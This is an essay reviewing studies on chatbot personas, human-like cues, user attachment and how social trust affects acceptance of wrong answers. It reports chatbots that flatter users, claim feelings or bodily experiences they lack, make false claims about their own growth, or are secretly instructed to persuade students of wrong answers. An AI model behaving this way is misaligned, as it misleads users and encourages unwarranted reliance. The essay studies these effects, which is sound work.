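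There is some evidence that language models differ from one another in consistent ways that look like traits. In *Not What, But How*, Pawar, Masud and colleagues (2026) asked three fairly small models 376,000 questions from Reddit. They compared the models on the three most common subjects for each of seven countries. In 19 of these 21 comparisons, Mistral's model generalised about groups of people most often, followed by Google's and then Meta's.

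But a single instruction can greatly weaken some traits. In tests by Pulipaka and colleagues, telling GPT-6 Astra to put accuracy first removed most of its sycophancy. Few people would think a colleague had a settled character if one instruction changed her behavior that much.

Asking the model about its character does not help much either. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) reports that, in nine evaluations, models' descriptions of their own behaviour mostly described AI assistants in general. Asking in the first person made the answers more favourable but no more specific to the model. *The Artificial Personality Model* describes a similar result by Contreras (2026), who designed a personality questionnaire for language models. The models' self-ratings on traits such as deference and boldness were consistent, but generally did not predict how human observers saw their behaviour.

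The objection is therefore partly right. Training can produce dispositions stable enough to measure, and calling them "only a role" adds little. Tests of a model's behaviour are a better guide to these dispositions than its statements about itself, because a chatbot's claim that it values honesty is weak evidence that it is honest.

### A personality from a few phrases

People can see a personality in a machine from only a few cues. In *Can Computer Personalities Be Human Personalities?*, Nass, Moon and colleagues (1995) used a standard test to classify 48 people as dominant or submissive, then paired each person at random with a dominant or submissive computer for a problem-solving task. Both computers gave the same underlying information. The dominant one used assertions and commands, expressed high confidence and always went first, while the submissive one used questions and suggestions,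 expressed low confidence and always went second.

People recognised the personalities easily. They rated the dominant computer as more dominant by more than one standard deviation (calculated from the published test statistic), but not as significantly more or less friendly or competent. But people whose personality resembled the computer's found it more competent, by about one standard deviation, and somewhat friendlier. They were also more satisfied with the session and with their own performance.

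The competence ratings are relevant to premise 4 because the matched computer's information was no better. However, each combination of personalities had only twelve people, and the questionnaires measured opinions, not whether anyone took the advice. Between people, expressing confidence is also a claim about how likely the speaker is to be right, so it is more than a matter of style. Later findings also conflict with these results. *The Artificial Personality Model* cites two studies, one co-written by Nass, in which people preferred a machine whose personality complemented their own.

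The same paper, from October 2026, reports three new experiments with 395 people in total. In one, 172 people asked a chatbot based on GPT-4o for film recommendations. Four versions of the chatbot were instructed to use aggressive, friendly or self-mocking humour, or to be serious, and a fifth had no personality instructions. People recognised the aggressive humour, rating it 4.0 in that version and at most 2.3 in the others. Satisfaction was lower with the aggressive version (2.8) than with the one without personality instructions (3.7). The friendly version scored 3.5, so its humour did not improve on GPT-4o's ordinary manner.

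Another of the experiments varied how machine-like the chatbot was as it helped 135 people judge whether three emails were phishing (attempts to trick them into giving away data). The sample greeting for the most machine-like version was German for "Human detected. Calculating answer," while the one for the most human-like version was casual and had a smiley. People noticed the difference, rating the two versions 4.1 and 2.3 for machine-likeness, but their trust in the recommendations did not differ significantly.

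This agrees with the null result in Schimmelpfennig and colleagues' points game, but it is weak evidence. Average answers to the single trust question ranged only from 1.09 to 1.17, so nearly everyone seems to have given the same answer. A longer trust questionnaire was too unreliable to use.

The experiments also suggest that people's knowledge of human personality is a poor guide to chatbots. In two of them, the researchers analysed which ratings went together. Manipulative and controlling behaviour formed a separate trait, but extraversion, one of the main dimensions of human personality, did not. In people, one trait gives some indication of others, but a user who makes the same inferences about a chatbot may see traits that it lacks.

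### How often models claim a human life

A persona is most human-like when the model claims feelings, relationships or a past. In a sample exchange from Ibrahim and colleagues, a user who gets anxious at parties asks how the model deals with uncomfortable situations. The model answers that it takes deep breaths and, if things get overwhelming, steps outside for a few minutes, although it has no body and can't have done either.

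Ibrahim and colleagues tested four systems from 2024 and found that claims of this kind were much rarer than validation. They suspect that developers train models to be friendly but to avoid mentioning a family or a childhood. The human-like behaviours were most frequent in conversations about friendship and life coaching. After a model had claimed a feeling or a bodily experience, its next reply was more likely to contain another such claim.

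To check that the behaviours matter to people, the researchers had 1,101 adults talk for 10 to 20 minutes with one of two versions of Gemini 1.5 Pro. The version told to show many human-like behaviours scored 4.0 out of 5 for human-likeness, and the version told to show few scored 3.25. The behaviour counts are less exact than they look, as human raters agreed in only 56 per cent of cases on whether a message showed empathy, compared with 87 per cent on whether it claimed a personal history.

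*INTIMA* (Kaffee, Pistilli and Jernite, 2025) tested four newer models with 368 messages of the kind people write to companions, based on Reddit posts by ChatGPT users. All four models encouraged companionship much more often than they set limits on it. The behaviors counted as encouragement include flattery and questions that keep the conversation going, as well as claims to have feelings.

A single reply often encouraged a bond with the user and also set limits on it. One message told the model that it was the only one who truly understood the user. Google's Gemma 3 replied that it did not experience things as humans do, but also that the message "really brightens my day (in a manner of speaking!)". Claude wrote that it was "genuinely glad" and encouraged the user to nurture their human relationships. OpenAI's o3-mini wrote that it would be there at any time.

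The messages in both tests invited human-like replies. Pawar and colleagues instead used questions that people had posted for other purposes, and found far fewer such replies. None of the human-like cues they looked for appeared in more than about 15 per cent of any model's replies, and those that did appear were mostly empathy, validation and expressions of emotion. But their study is biased towards finding too few cues, because each model replied only once to each question, so behaviour that develops over several turns could not appear. One of the tested models also judged the replies.

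Together, the measurements support premise 2 only in the weaker form "often, in some settings". Models seldom claim to have a human life when users want information, but do so more often when users want company. People already looking for a companion therefore get the most human-like persona.

A model's reply can also depend on what the user has confided earlier, which a test with single messages would miss. In *Beyond Small Talk*, Kwok, Ning and colleagues (2026) used simulated users who made equally personal remarks after different histories, such as small talk or a series of painful confessions. The models' replies could differ depending on the history, particularly in whether they accepted or challenged the user's way of seeing things. The difference grew with the amount of earlier intimate disclosure and lasted for several turns after the user had returned to lighter subjects. For several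 behaviours, the models differed most consistently from human supporters when a user drew back after opening up.

### Weeks of use

Researchers cannot tell from conversations of a few minutes whether people become attached to a persona. Fang and colleagues at MIT and OpenAI (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, followed 981 people who used ChatGPT for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or an expressive voice, and to personal, impersonal or open-ended conversations. These assignments made little consistent difference, but people who used the chatbot more were lonelier at the end, socialised less, depended on it more emotionally and showed more signs of problematic use.

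Participants chose how long to talk, so the study does not establish that heavy use made them lonely; lonely people may talk to chatbots more. The trial also had no group without a chatbot, so it cannot show whether four weeks of ordinary use helps or harms.

In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) randomly assigned 183 people to chat with a companion chatbot or play word games for ten minutes a day over 21 days. On average, the companion had no significant effect on people's social health or relationships, though with about 90 people in each group, the trial could have missed a modest effect. Within the companion group, people who wanted social connection more tended to see the chatbot as more human-like, and those who saw it that way reported that it had affected their relationships more. These findings are correlational.

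*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* reports a four-week British trial that varied how relationship-seeking the model was, which makes it the best test of the persona itself. People found relationship-seeking models appealing at first, but less so over time. Over the same weeks, they showed more signs of attachment and a stronger intention to seek AI companionship in future. A moderately relationship-seeking model had the strongest effects. A month of use brought no detectable benefit to psychological or social health. The growth in attachment complicates Heyselaar's idea that social responses wear off with novelty.

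A small deployment in Japan shows that people don't automatically become attached to a companion. In *Where the Evidence Lives*, Ikeda and Ishikawa (2026) gave nine of their colleagues a companion called Lita for about a month. Lita had a childlike manner, started conversations and had a memory designed to build up a picture of each user and of its own development. Afterwards, most users described Lita as someone they didn't really know yet. Asked for a single word, one chose "passer-by" and another "drifting ghost". Users gave low ratings to the statement that they would miss it.

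Lita's notes about itself described it as changing and growing through its conversations. Ikeda and Ishikawa checked the software and found that two of its three layers of memory had never accumulated anything. This was because the program compared entries by splitting them at spaces, which written Japanese does not put between words. Most users rejected the false claim that Lita was changing and growing without seeing the code, and only one of the nine agreed with it. They were less able to judge its memory, and their average rating of whether Lita had understood their interests was at the midpoint, although the program had discarded 74 per cent of its observations about users.

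Nine colleagues of the developers cannot represent people who seek out a companion, but the case shows what premise 3 means in practice. When a friend says "you've changed me", the listener can usually find signs of it in the friend's life. Lita's users could judge only how it behaved towards them, and the company owned the records that would have shown whether they had changed it.

### The withdrawal of GPT-4o

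Some of the strongest attachments that users have shown publicly have been to a default assistant. On 7 August 2025, OpenAI released GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o, whose faulty update it had withdrawn that spring, from ChatGPT's menu. Many users protested, some using the language of bereavement, and within days the company restored the model for paying subscribers. It retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, saying that only 0.1 per cent of users still chose it each day, a share that amounts to a few hundred thousand of ChatGPT's hundreds of millions of users.

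Huiqian Lai's *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) analyses posts from the protest. Some users had built their work around GPT-4o, and others felt they had lost a companion. Lai concludes that leaving users no choice helped turn individual complaints into a campaign. The protest therefore doesn't measure attachment alone, since people also complain when a company withdraws a reliable tool without notice.

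Grief also doesn't require a mistaken belief. People mourn a cancelled television series while knowing that the characters never existed. The protesters addressed their demands to OpenAI, which suggests that they knew who controlled the model. Grief combined with that knowledge is the kind of response that CASA describes. However, the posts come from people who cared enough to write, and they cannot show how common such attachment is or whether it made anyone believe GPT-4o's errors.

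The case also bears on whether a trained character is the model's own. Users noticed that GPT-5 behaved differently under the same product name, so the character they missed was a real pattern of behaviour, but the company could withdraw it. Users who take a model's familiar manner as a sign that it is as reliable as before have no guarantee that either the manner or the reliability will last beyond the next release.

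### When a user asks for a doctor

A user can know that a chatbot is playing a role and still not know which of its statements to believe. Suppose a man with back pain, who already takes ibuprofen, asks a chatbot to play Dr Marsh, a family doctor with thirty years' experience, and then asks whether he can add naproxen. "Dr Marsh" replies that many of his patients have taken both and that it is fine for a few days. The man takes both. The two drugs are of the same type, and taking them together raises the risk of stomach bleeding. Good current models would probably warn him about this.

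| Content of the reply | The man's attitude |
|---|---|
| Dr Marsh exists and is a qualified doctor | He pretends this, and knows it is false |
| Dr Marsh's patients have taken both drugs | He pretends this, but it may still reassure him |
| Taking both drugs is safe for a few days | He believes this and acts on it |
| A doctor would have mentioned any serious risk | He believes this, although the reply does not state it |

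The man knows that he is talking to a program, and would say so if asked. He could learn facts from a fiction that was linked to them, as in Mallory's example of the Italian boot, but Dr Marsh's experience is not based on real patients. The invented patients serve as evidence for a real claim about medicine, and the wording does not distinguish the invention from the claim.

The fourth belief is the easiest to miss. A real doctor's silence about a risk is informative, because the doctor has a duty to mention it and can lose their licence for failing to. A language model playing a doctor copies the manner but has no such duty, so its silence is not informative in the same way.

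The man may not have meant to play a game, since people also write "you are a doctor" in the hope of a more expert answer. The request looks the same either way, so the model may produce a careful summary of medical advice or a plausible line for a television doctor. On Shanahan and colleagues' account, the false answer could come from wrong information, from invention or from the role itself. The man could test whether the role contributed by asking the same question in a new conversation without it. If the answer changes, the role probably affected it.

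Role-play may also remove a warning that the user would otherwise have seen. Karami and colleagues wrote some of their prompts as role-play because they expected a fictional setting to give the model "fictional permission" for human-like talk that it would otherwise disclaim. The model could also omit medical cautions in role-play, since advice to consult a doctor would not fit the character of a confident family doctor.

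To measure how much the role contributes, researchers could show people the same wrong answer from "Dr Marsh", from a character with no medical training and from the default assistant, and count how many accept it in each case. If more people accepted the answer from Dr Marsh, even though they all knew he was invented, the pretended expertise would have increased their reliance. In the meantime, a developer can have the model drop the role whenever a reply could affect someone's health, give the warning in its ordinary voice, and then offer to continue the scene.

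## How social trust changes the cost of errors

A false answer about naproxen does no harm until somebody acts on it. The total harm from a model's errors is the number of errors, times the share users accept, times the average harm from each accepted error. According to premises 4 and 5, social cues raise the share users accept.

### Trust, reliance and calibration

People can trust someone's goodwill without trusting their ability. A woman with a broken wrist may be sure that her neighbour wants the best for her but still rather have a surgeon she dislikes set the bone. For most factual questions, ability is what matters. Goodwill matters more when the adviser could gain from a bad answer, for example if a shop's chatbot recommends the shop's own vitamins. Warmth is a sign of goodwill, so it should have little effect on whether people believe a chatbot about biology. The ratings that Kadambi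 and colleagues collected partly fit this, since competence raised trust far more than warmth did.

Yazan and colleagues use "overreliance" for accepting a wrong answer from an AI and "underreliance" for rejecting a right one. A trust questionnaire measures neither, because a researcher would need to know which answers were wrong and which ones the person accepted.

Good calibration also requires users to accept a larger share of a model's right answers than of its wrong ones. Comparing totals can't show whether they do, because a user could accept 90 per cent of the answers from a model that is right 90 per cent of the time and still accept all of its errors.

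### A worked example

In a hypothetical example, a chatbot gives 1,000 answers, of which 100 are wrong. A cautious user accepts 90 per cent of the right answers and 50 per cent of the wrong ones. A trusting user accepts 95 per cent of the right answers and 80 per cent of the wrong ones.

| | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious user, 100 errors | 810 | 50 |
| Trusting user, 100 errors | 855 | 80 |
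| Trusting user of a warmer model, 150 errors | about 808 | 120 |

With the same model, the trusting user accepts 45 more right answers and 30 more wrong ones. Trust therefore helps overall unless accepting a wrong answer does more than 1.5 times as much harm as accepting a right one does good (45 divided by 30). It probably helps with film recommendations, since a bad film spoils an evening about as much as a good one improves it, but almost certainly does more harm than good with doses of medicine.

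Now suppose the developer makes the model warmer and it makes more errors, as did the models that Ibrahim and colleagues trained for warmth. If it is wrong 150 times, the trusting user accepts slightly fewer right answers than the cautious user of the original model did, so the gain from trust is gone. The trusting user also accepts 120 errors, compared with the cautious user's 50. The model makes 1.5 times as many errors and the user accepts 1.6 times as large a share of them, so the user accepts 2.4 times as many errors in total. Measuring only one of these effects would leave out much of the increase.

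The example also shows why the total number of accepted answers is misleading. The model is right 900 times. The cautious user accepts 860 answers and the trusting user accepts 935, so both totals are about equally close to 900. But the cautious user accepts right answers 40 percentage points more often than wrong ones, and the trusting user only 15 points more often.

The real effects of tone may be smaller than this. In the experiment by Yazan and colleagues, warm wording roughly doubled the odds that people would agree with a wrong answer (calculated from the published coefficients). It raised the odds of agreement with a right answer by nearly as much, though this second effect narrowly missed statistical significance. So warmth seems to have made people more agreeable in general, without helping them tell right from wrong. If it affected the cautious user the same way, they would accept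 about 853 right answers and 67 wrong ones. The warmth would then be a net benefit unless accepting a wrong answer did more than about 2.6 times as much harm as accepting a right one did good.

### Which beliefs go with taking advice

If people rely on a chatbot because they attribute a mind to it, those who attribute more of a mind to it should follow its advice more. Colombatto, Birch and Fleming (2025) tested this with 410 Americans in *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*. Participants answered 40 questions about which of two countries had the larger or smaller population. After each answer they saw "ChatGPT's choice" and could change their own. The advice actually came from people who had taken the quiz earlier, and it was right 62 per cent of the time, about as often as the participants themselves.

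Participants also rated how capable ChatGPT was of consciousness and of 20 mental states. The ratings formed two groups, which the researchers call intelligence (knowing, planning, remembering) and experience (happiness, fear, guilt). On a scale from 1 to 100, participants gave ChatGPT an average of 59 for intelligence and 12 for experience.

People who thought ChatGPT more intelligent took its advice more often, while those who thought it more capable of feelings took it slightly less often. People who thought it more conscious said they trusted it more in general (a correlation of 0.25), but they were no more likely to follow its advice (−0.10). The study is correlational, and it used a population quiz, for which an adviser's feelings are irrelevant. Colombatto and colleagues point out that feelings may matter more when the advice concerns a relationship or mental health.

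These results weaken the argument that people believe a chatbot more because phrases like "I'm so sorry" make it seem to have feelings. Fluent and friendly text could still increase trust by making the chatbot seem more capable. Kadambi's participants did rate the warmer chatbot as somewhat more competent.

The participants were also poorly calibrated. When ChatGPT disagreed with them, they switched 58 per cent of the time, and their accuracy stayed at 63 per cent. Those who happened to receive better advice were not significantly more willing to take it. Nobody told them which answers were right, and they were no less willing to switch in the last 20 questions than in the first 20.

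### Experiments that vary human-like cues

Correlations cannot show whether a cue changes behaviour. Chen, Dharmasiri and colleagues (2025), in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions*, had 604 Americans watch either no video or a short one that presented language models as machines, tools or companions. They then answered eight obscure factual questions with help from an invented model called Theta. Half of Theta's answers were wrong, and half contradicted themselves. According to one answer, people can dive at the sunken city of Port Royal, but the authorities have banned diving there.

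The companion video led people to attribute more of a mind to language models, as it had in an earlier study with 470 people. It didn't change how often they adopted Theta's answers, which was between 74 and 77 per cent in all four groups. However, people watched the video before the task, and Theta was equally friendly in every group. The experiment therefore tested the effect of what people have heard about chatbots, and a friendly manner in every reply might influence them more.

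*Trust Me, I'm a Chatbot* (Oleksa, 2026), a bachelor's thesis at Leiden University, varied the chatbot's manner. In the main experiment, 108 people judged four moral dilemmas on a sliding scale, such as whether a junior accountant should report her mentor. They then received advice from a neutral chatbot, a warm one, or one that said "we" and treated the dilemma as a shared problem. On average, people moved 19 per cent of the way towards the chatbot's recommendation when it was neutral, 26 per cent when it was warm and 14 per cent when it said "we". These differences were not statistically significant.

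This null result is weak evidence about the effect of warmth, because participants did not find the warm chatbot any warmer than the neutral one. In an exploratory analysis, people who were unsure of their first judgement followed the warm chatbot more than the neutral one. This difference would matter if it were real, because unsure people most need advice, but searching through subgroups of a small sample often turns up such differences by chance.

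In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants entered a lottery for £97 and chose how much of the prize to give to a malaria charity if they won. Some first discussed the choice with ChatGPT, some discussed it with another participant, and the rest received no advice. Participants rated ChatGPT as far more trustworthy than the human advisers, by 0.92 standard deviations. Yet average donations did not differ statistically significantly, at £26 after ChatGPT's advice, £28 after a person's and £30 without advice.

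People may have followed the adviser they trusted, even if the donations don't show it. When ChatGPT and the human advisers named an amount, their suggestions averaged £37 and £36, so donations would have been similar even if everyone had obeyed. ChatGPT also affirmed the person's plan in 87 per cent of conversations, compared with 47 per cent for human advisers. Someone who follows advice to do what they already intended behaves the same way as someone who ignores it, so an experiment that counts only changes of mind will miss reliance on a sycophantic chatbot.

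In the same study, participants who found their adviser more sycophantic also found it less manipulative, whether the adviser was ChatGPT or a person. This suggests that agreement may increase people's trust in an adviser's goodwill, which would give a manipulative adviser good reason to agree with them first.

### How far ratings carry over to behaviour

These experiments, together with the points game run by Schimmelpfennig and colleagues, allow a rough comparison between what people said about a chatbot and what they did.

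| Study | Difference in ratings | Difference in behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Colombatto and colleagues | People who saw more consciousness in ChatGPT reported more trust | They took no more advice |
| Chen and colleagues | The companion video raised belief in the model's mental abilities | No detectable change in answers adopted |
| Maier and colleagues | ChatGPT seemed much more trustworthy than a person | No detectable change in donations |
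| Schimmelpfennig and colleagues | Human-like design made the chatbot seem more human | Almost no change in points entrusted |
| Oleksa | The warm chatbot did not seem warmer | No detectable change in judgements |
| Yazan and colleagues | The warm chatbot seemed warmer | More agreement with wrong answers |

Only the experiment in the last row found that a friendlier manner made people accept more errors. It is also the only one that combined a manner people noticed with factual answers that were sometimes wrong, so it comes closest to the situation in premise 4. But its result needs replication, and the other rows show that it is unsafe to infer behaviour from a questionnaire.

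Questions about trust in a chatbot's advice on a specific task are a fair guide to behaviour, at least when people answer them straight after doing the task. In the population quiz, people's stated trust in ChatGPT's advice on that task correlated at 0.58 with how often they took it, compared with 0.41 for their trust in ChatGPT in general. Questions about whether a chatbot seems human or conscious are a bad guide to behaviour.

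### What people learn from a chatbot's record

Users might correct any misplaced trust by noticing when a chatbot is wrong. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, tested how well they do this. Psychology students answered 30 two-option questions about physics, logic, probability and facts. They then discussed five of the questions with a chatbot based on GPT-4.5, secretly instructed to argue for a particular option as persuasively as it could. During the first four conversations, the chatbot was always right, right half the time or always wrong. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the student.

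The 123 students in the first experiment learned the correct answer after each conversation, but the 128 other students in the second did not. The table shows how many adopted the chatbot's answer in the fifth conversation.

| The chatbot's first four answers | Students who learned the correct answers | Students who did not |
|---|---|---|
| All right | 95% | 90% |
| Half right | 80% | 88% |
| All wrong | 61% | 89% |

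Without feedback, a chatbot that had been wrong all four times was as persuasive as one that had been right every time. Some of the students rated the bad chatbot as making mistakes more often than the good one (4.0 against 3.0 on a seven-point scale), but then followed it just as readily.

Students were easy to persuade on the fifth question because they had been unsure of the answer. A third experiment, with 420 students, used a question that each had answered correctly and with great confidence, and the chatbot always argued for the wrong option. Without feedback, 38 per cent of students abandoned their correct answer after discussing it with the previously good chatbot and 48 per cent after discussing it with the bad one, a difference that could be due to chance. With feedback, 67 per cent did so with the good chatbot and 21 per cent with the bad one.

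Jones and colleagues did not vary the chatbot's friendliness, so their experiments are more relevant to premise 5 than to premise 4. They also didn't tell students in the first two experiments that the adviser was an AI. Few ordinary chatbots are instructed to argue for falsehoods, so the acceptance rates are probably higher than in everyday use. The comparison between students with and without feedback is more informative, because both groups faced the same persuasion.

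Flattery was the persuasive strategy most closely associated with success, although a chatbot may also flatter people more once they begin to agree. Students who received feedback could tell that the bad chatbot was often wrong, but not why. They thought it was about as likely that somebody had instructed it to mislead them as that it had made mistakes. A user who can't tell whether a chatbot is bad at a subject or was set up to mislead doesn't know whether to avoid it for that subject or for all of them.

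### How an error gets past the user

Even if social cues raise acceptance, it matters how they do so, because each route calls for a different remedy.

| Route | Status |
|---|---|
| The user accepts more without checking any less | Shown for warm wording, in one experiment |
| The user checks less | Shown as a correlation with trust; not shown for any social cue |
| The user is reluctant to challenge the chatbot | Inferred |
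| The user forgives an error after an apology | Mixed evidence |
| The user returns to the same source | Shown for willingness to return; the harm is inferred |

In the study by Yazan and colleagues, 82 of the 199 participants opened an outside web page (not counting AI tools) for all six questions, and 63 never opened one. Participants who trusted chatbots more checked less, but the trust questionnaire came at the end, so part of the link may come from people trusting chatbots less after checking and finding mistakes.

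If people are polite to computers, as Nass and colleagues reported, they would be reluctant to challenge a chatbot, but that politeness effect has not replicated well, and none of these studies measured such reluctance. A pilot for the Leiden thesis points in the opposite direction, because a social response to the chatbot lowered reliance on it. When the chatbot kept to its recommendation, some of the 12 participants called it stubborn, and in about 27 per cent of trials people moved away from its advice. One participant explained, "If you're being stubborn, then I'll be stubborn too".

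Evidence is mixed on whether people are more forgiving of errors by human-like systems. Colombatto and colleagues cite a 2016 experiment in which people were slower to lose trust in a human-like agent after seeing it make errors. But *Humanizing Machines* (2025) cites studies in which human-like language raised expectations, so that a single failure made people angrier and less satisfied. Turel and Cui found that a plain apology did not restore reliance, whereas Sen and Lee found that people considered a chatbot more credible when it corrected itself than when somebody else corrected it. A friendly manner may soften people's reactions to a chatbot's small errors and worsen their reactions to a serious one, though no experiment here compared small and serious errors.

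People who trust a chatbot may return to it with further questions, which can leave an error undetected. People in the experiments of Cheng and colleagues were more willing to return to an approving chatbot. In the study by Yazan and colleagues, people who trusted chatbots more were more likely to put further questions to the chatbot that had given the answer, but people who sent it more messages also got more answers right. Only its opening answers were fixed in advance, and it could search the web when someone questioned it, so it may sometimes have found its own mistake. Asking the same chatbot again is a poor check if it repeats itself or agrees with whatever the user suggests, but a better one if it looks the matter up again.

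Premise 5 therefore has uneven support. Users without feedback do miss errors, even from a very bad adviser. One experiment on warmth directly supports the claim that friendly cues make them miss more. None of these studies measured how much harm an accepted error caused.

### Whether better models make trust reasonable

As models improve, users have some reason to trust them more. If the chatbot in the worked example made only 10 errors in 1,000 answers, the cautious user would accept 5 of them and the trusting user 8. The extra trust would then benefit the user unless an accepted error did more than 16.5 times as much harm as a right answer did good. A user who accepted half of all errors can at most double that share by checking less. If a new model makes fewer than half as many errors as the old one, that user will therefore accept fewer errors per 1,000 answers, even if they stop checking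 altogether.

Checking also gets less rewarding as errors become rarer. A user has to check about 10 answers to find an error if 100 in 1,000 are wrong, but about 100 answers if only 10 in 1,000 are wrong. At two minutes a check, finding each error would then take more than three hours, and for most questions a sensible person would stop checking.

But the students without feedback followed the good chatbot and the bad one alike, so their trust didn't depend on how good the chatbot was. Such users do well when the model is reliable but have no protection when it isn't, for instance after a faulty update or on a subject it handles badly.

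A good record can also make a rare error more persuasive. In the third experiment by Jones and colleagues, a chatbot gave four right answers and then a wrong one. The wrong answer led 38 per cent of students to abandon a correct answer if they had received no feedback, and 67 per cent if they knew how well the chatbot had done. It was reasonable for these students to consider advice from a source that had just been right four times, and they had no way of telling that the fifth answer was different.

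None of these experiments tested the case in the objection, an adviser that is wrong only once in a hundred answers. In most of them the adviser was wrong about half the time, and Jones and colleagues told students not to look anything up. So there is evidence that a good record makes people accept more answers, but none on how much people still check when errors are rare.

The harm from each error may matter more than either. A false answer in a chat does harm only if the user acts on it. An agent is a model that carries out tasks such as sending email or buying things, so its mistakes do harm unless the user intervenes. If the agent doesn't ask for approval, the acceptance rate is close to 100 per cent.

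Suppose an agent makes 10 mistakes in 1,000 tasks, each correct task saves two minutes, and cautious and trusting users approve its proposals at the same rates as they accept answers. The trusting user then saves more time overall than the cautious one, unless the average mistake wastes more than 33 minutes. Ordering the wrong printer paper wastes less than that, but sending a salary list to the wrong client does far more harm, which an apology can't undo. Users could therefore reasonably let an agent buy paper unsupervised but insist on approving every email with an attachment. It is an open question whether a warm or apologetic agent gets its proposals approved more easily, and Chen and colleagues list delegation among the tasks that still need study.

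### Remedies aimed at reliance

A remedy should make people more likely to accept correct answers and less likely to accept wrong ones. One that makes them accept fewer of both only replaces over-reliance with under-reliance.

Stated uncertainty can do this if the model expresses it about the answers most likely to be wrong. According to Chen and colleagues, earlier studies found that it can reduce reliance. Suppose that the chatbot in the worked example marks 150 of its 1,000 answers as uncertain, including 70 of the 100 wrong ones, and that the trusting user treats marked answers as the cautious user would. The trusting user now accepts 851 right answers and 59 wrong ones, which keeps nearly all the benefit of trust and removes most of the extra errors. If the chatbot marked 150 answers at random, the user would still accept about 76 wrong ones. Adding "I may be mistaken" to every reply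 would give the user no information about which answers are wrong.

Explanations are riskier. Chen and colleagues cite studies in which explanations increased reliance, and Yazan and colleagues cite one in which people given ChatGPT's explanations were less accurate when ChatGPT was wrong. A language model can easily produce a fluent explanation whether its answer is right or wrong.

Links to sources help only people who open them. The chatbots in the study by Yazan and colleagues always gave links, but these made up only 1 per cent of the pages participants visited outside AI tools. Participants who wanted to check an answer used a search engine instead. This makes the check more independent of the chatbot, which may link to pages that seem to support its mistake. But opening more ordinary web pages did not predict more right answers, whereas consulting other AI tools did. The researchers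 had picked questions for which search results were misleading, so web search probably works better for other questions.

Prompts to check have a similar weakness. Every question in that study came with a web search button, but nearly a third of participants never opened an outside page other than an AI tool. Jones and colleagues warned students that the adviser "may not always be correct" and that they should think critically. Without feedback, about nine in ten still adopted its answer on the question they were unsure about. The study had no group without the warning, so the warning may have helped a little. With only a general warning, users still have to work out which answer to doubt.

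In the experiment by Chen and colleagues, telling people how language models work had a narrow effect. Those who had watched the "machines" video adopted 57 per cent of Theta's self-contradictory answers, compared with an average of 62 per cent across all groups, but accepted its consistent answers as readily as the other groups did. They seem to have read more carefully. But Theta's consistent answers were wrong as often as its contradictory ones, and careful reading can't reveal an error that is consistent with the rest of the reply.

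Feedback had the largest effect in any of these experiments and is the hardest to provide. Jones and colleagues note that people mostly ask chatbots about things they don't know, and that the results of financial or career advice may arrive late or have several possible causes. Users can create some feedback themselves. A nurse could ask a new chatbot 20 questions about wound care, where she would recognise a wrong answer, before asking it about her pension. She would learn little about its accuracy on pensions, but if it made mistakes in a confident and friendly tone, she would learn that she can't use its tone to tell when it is wrong.
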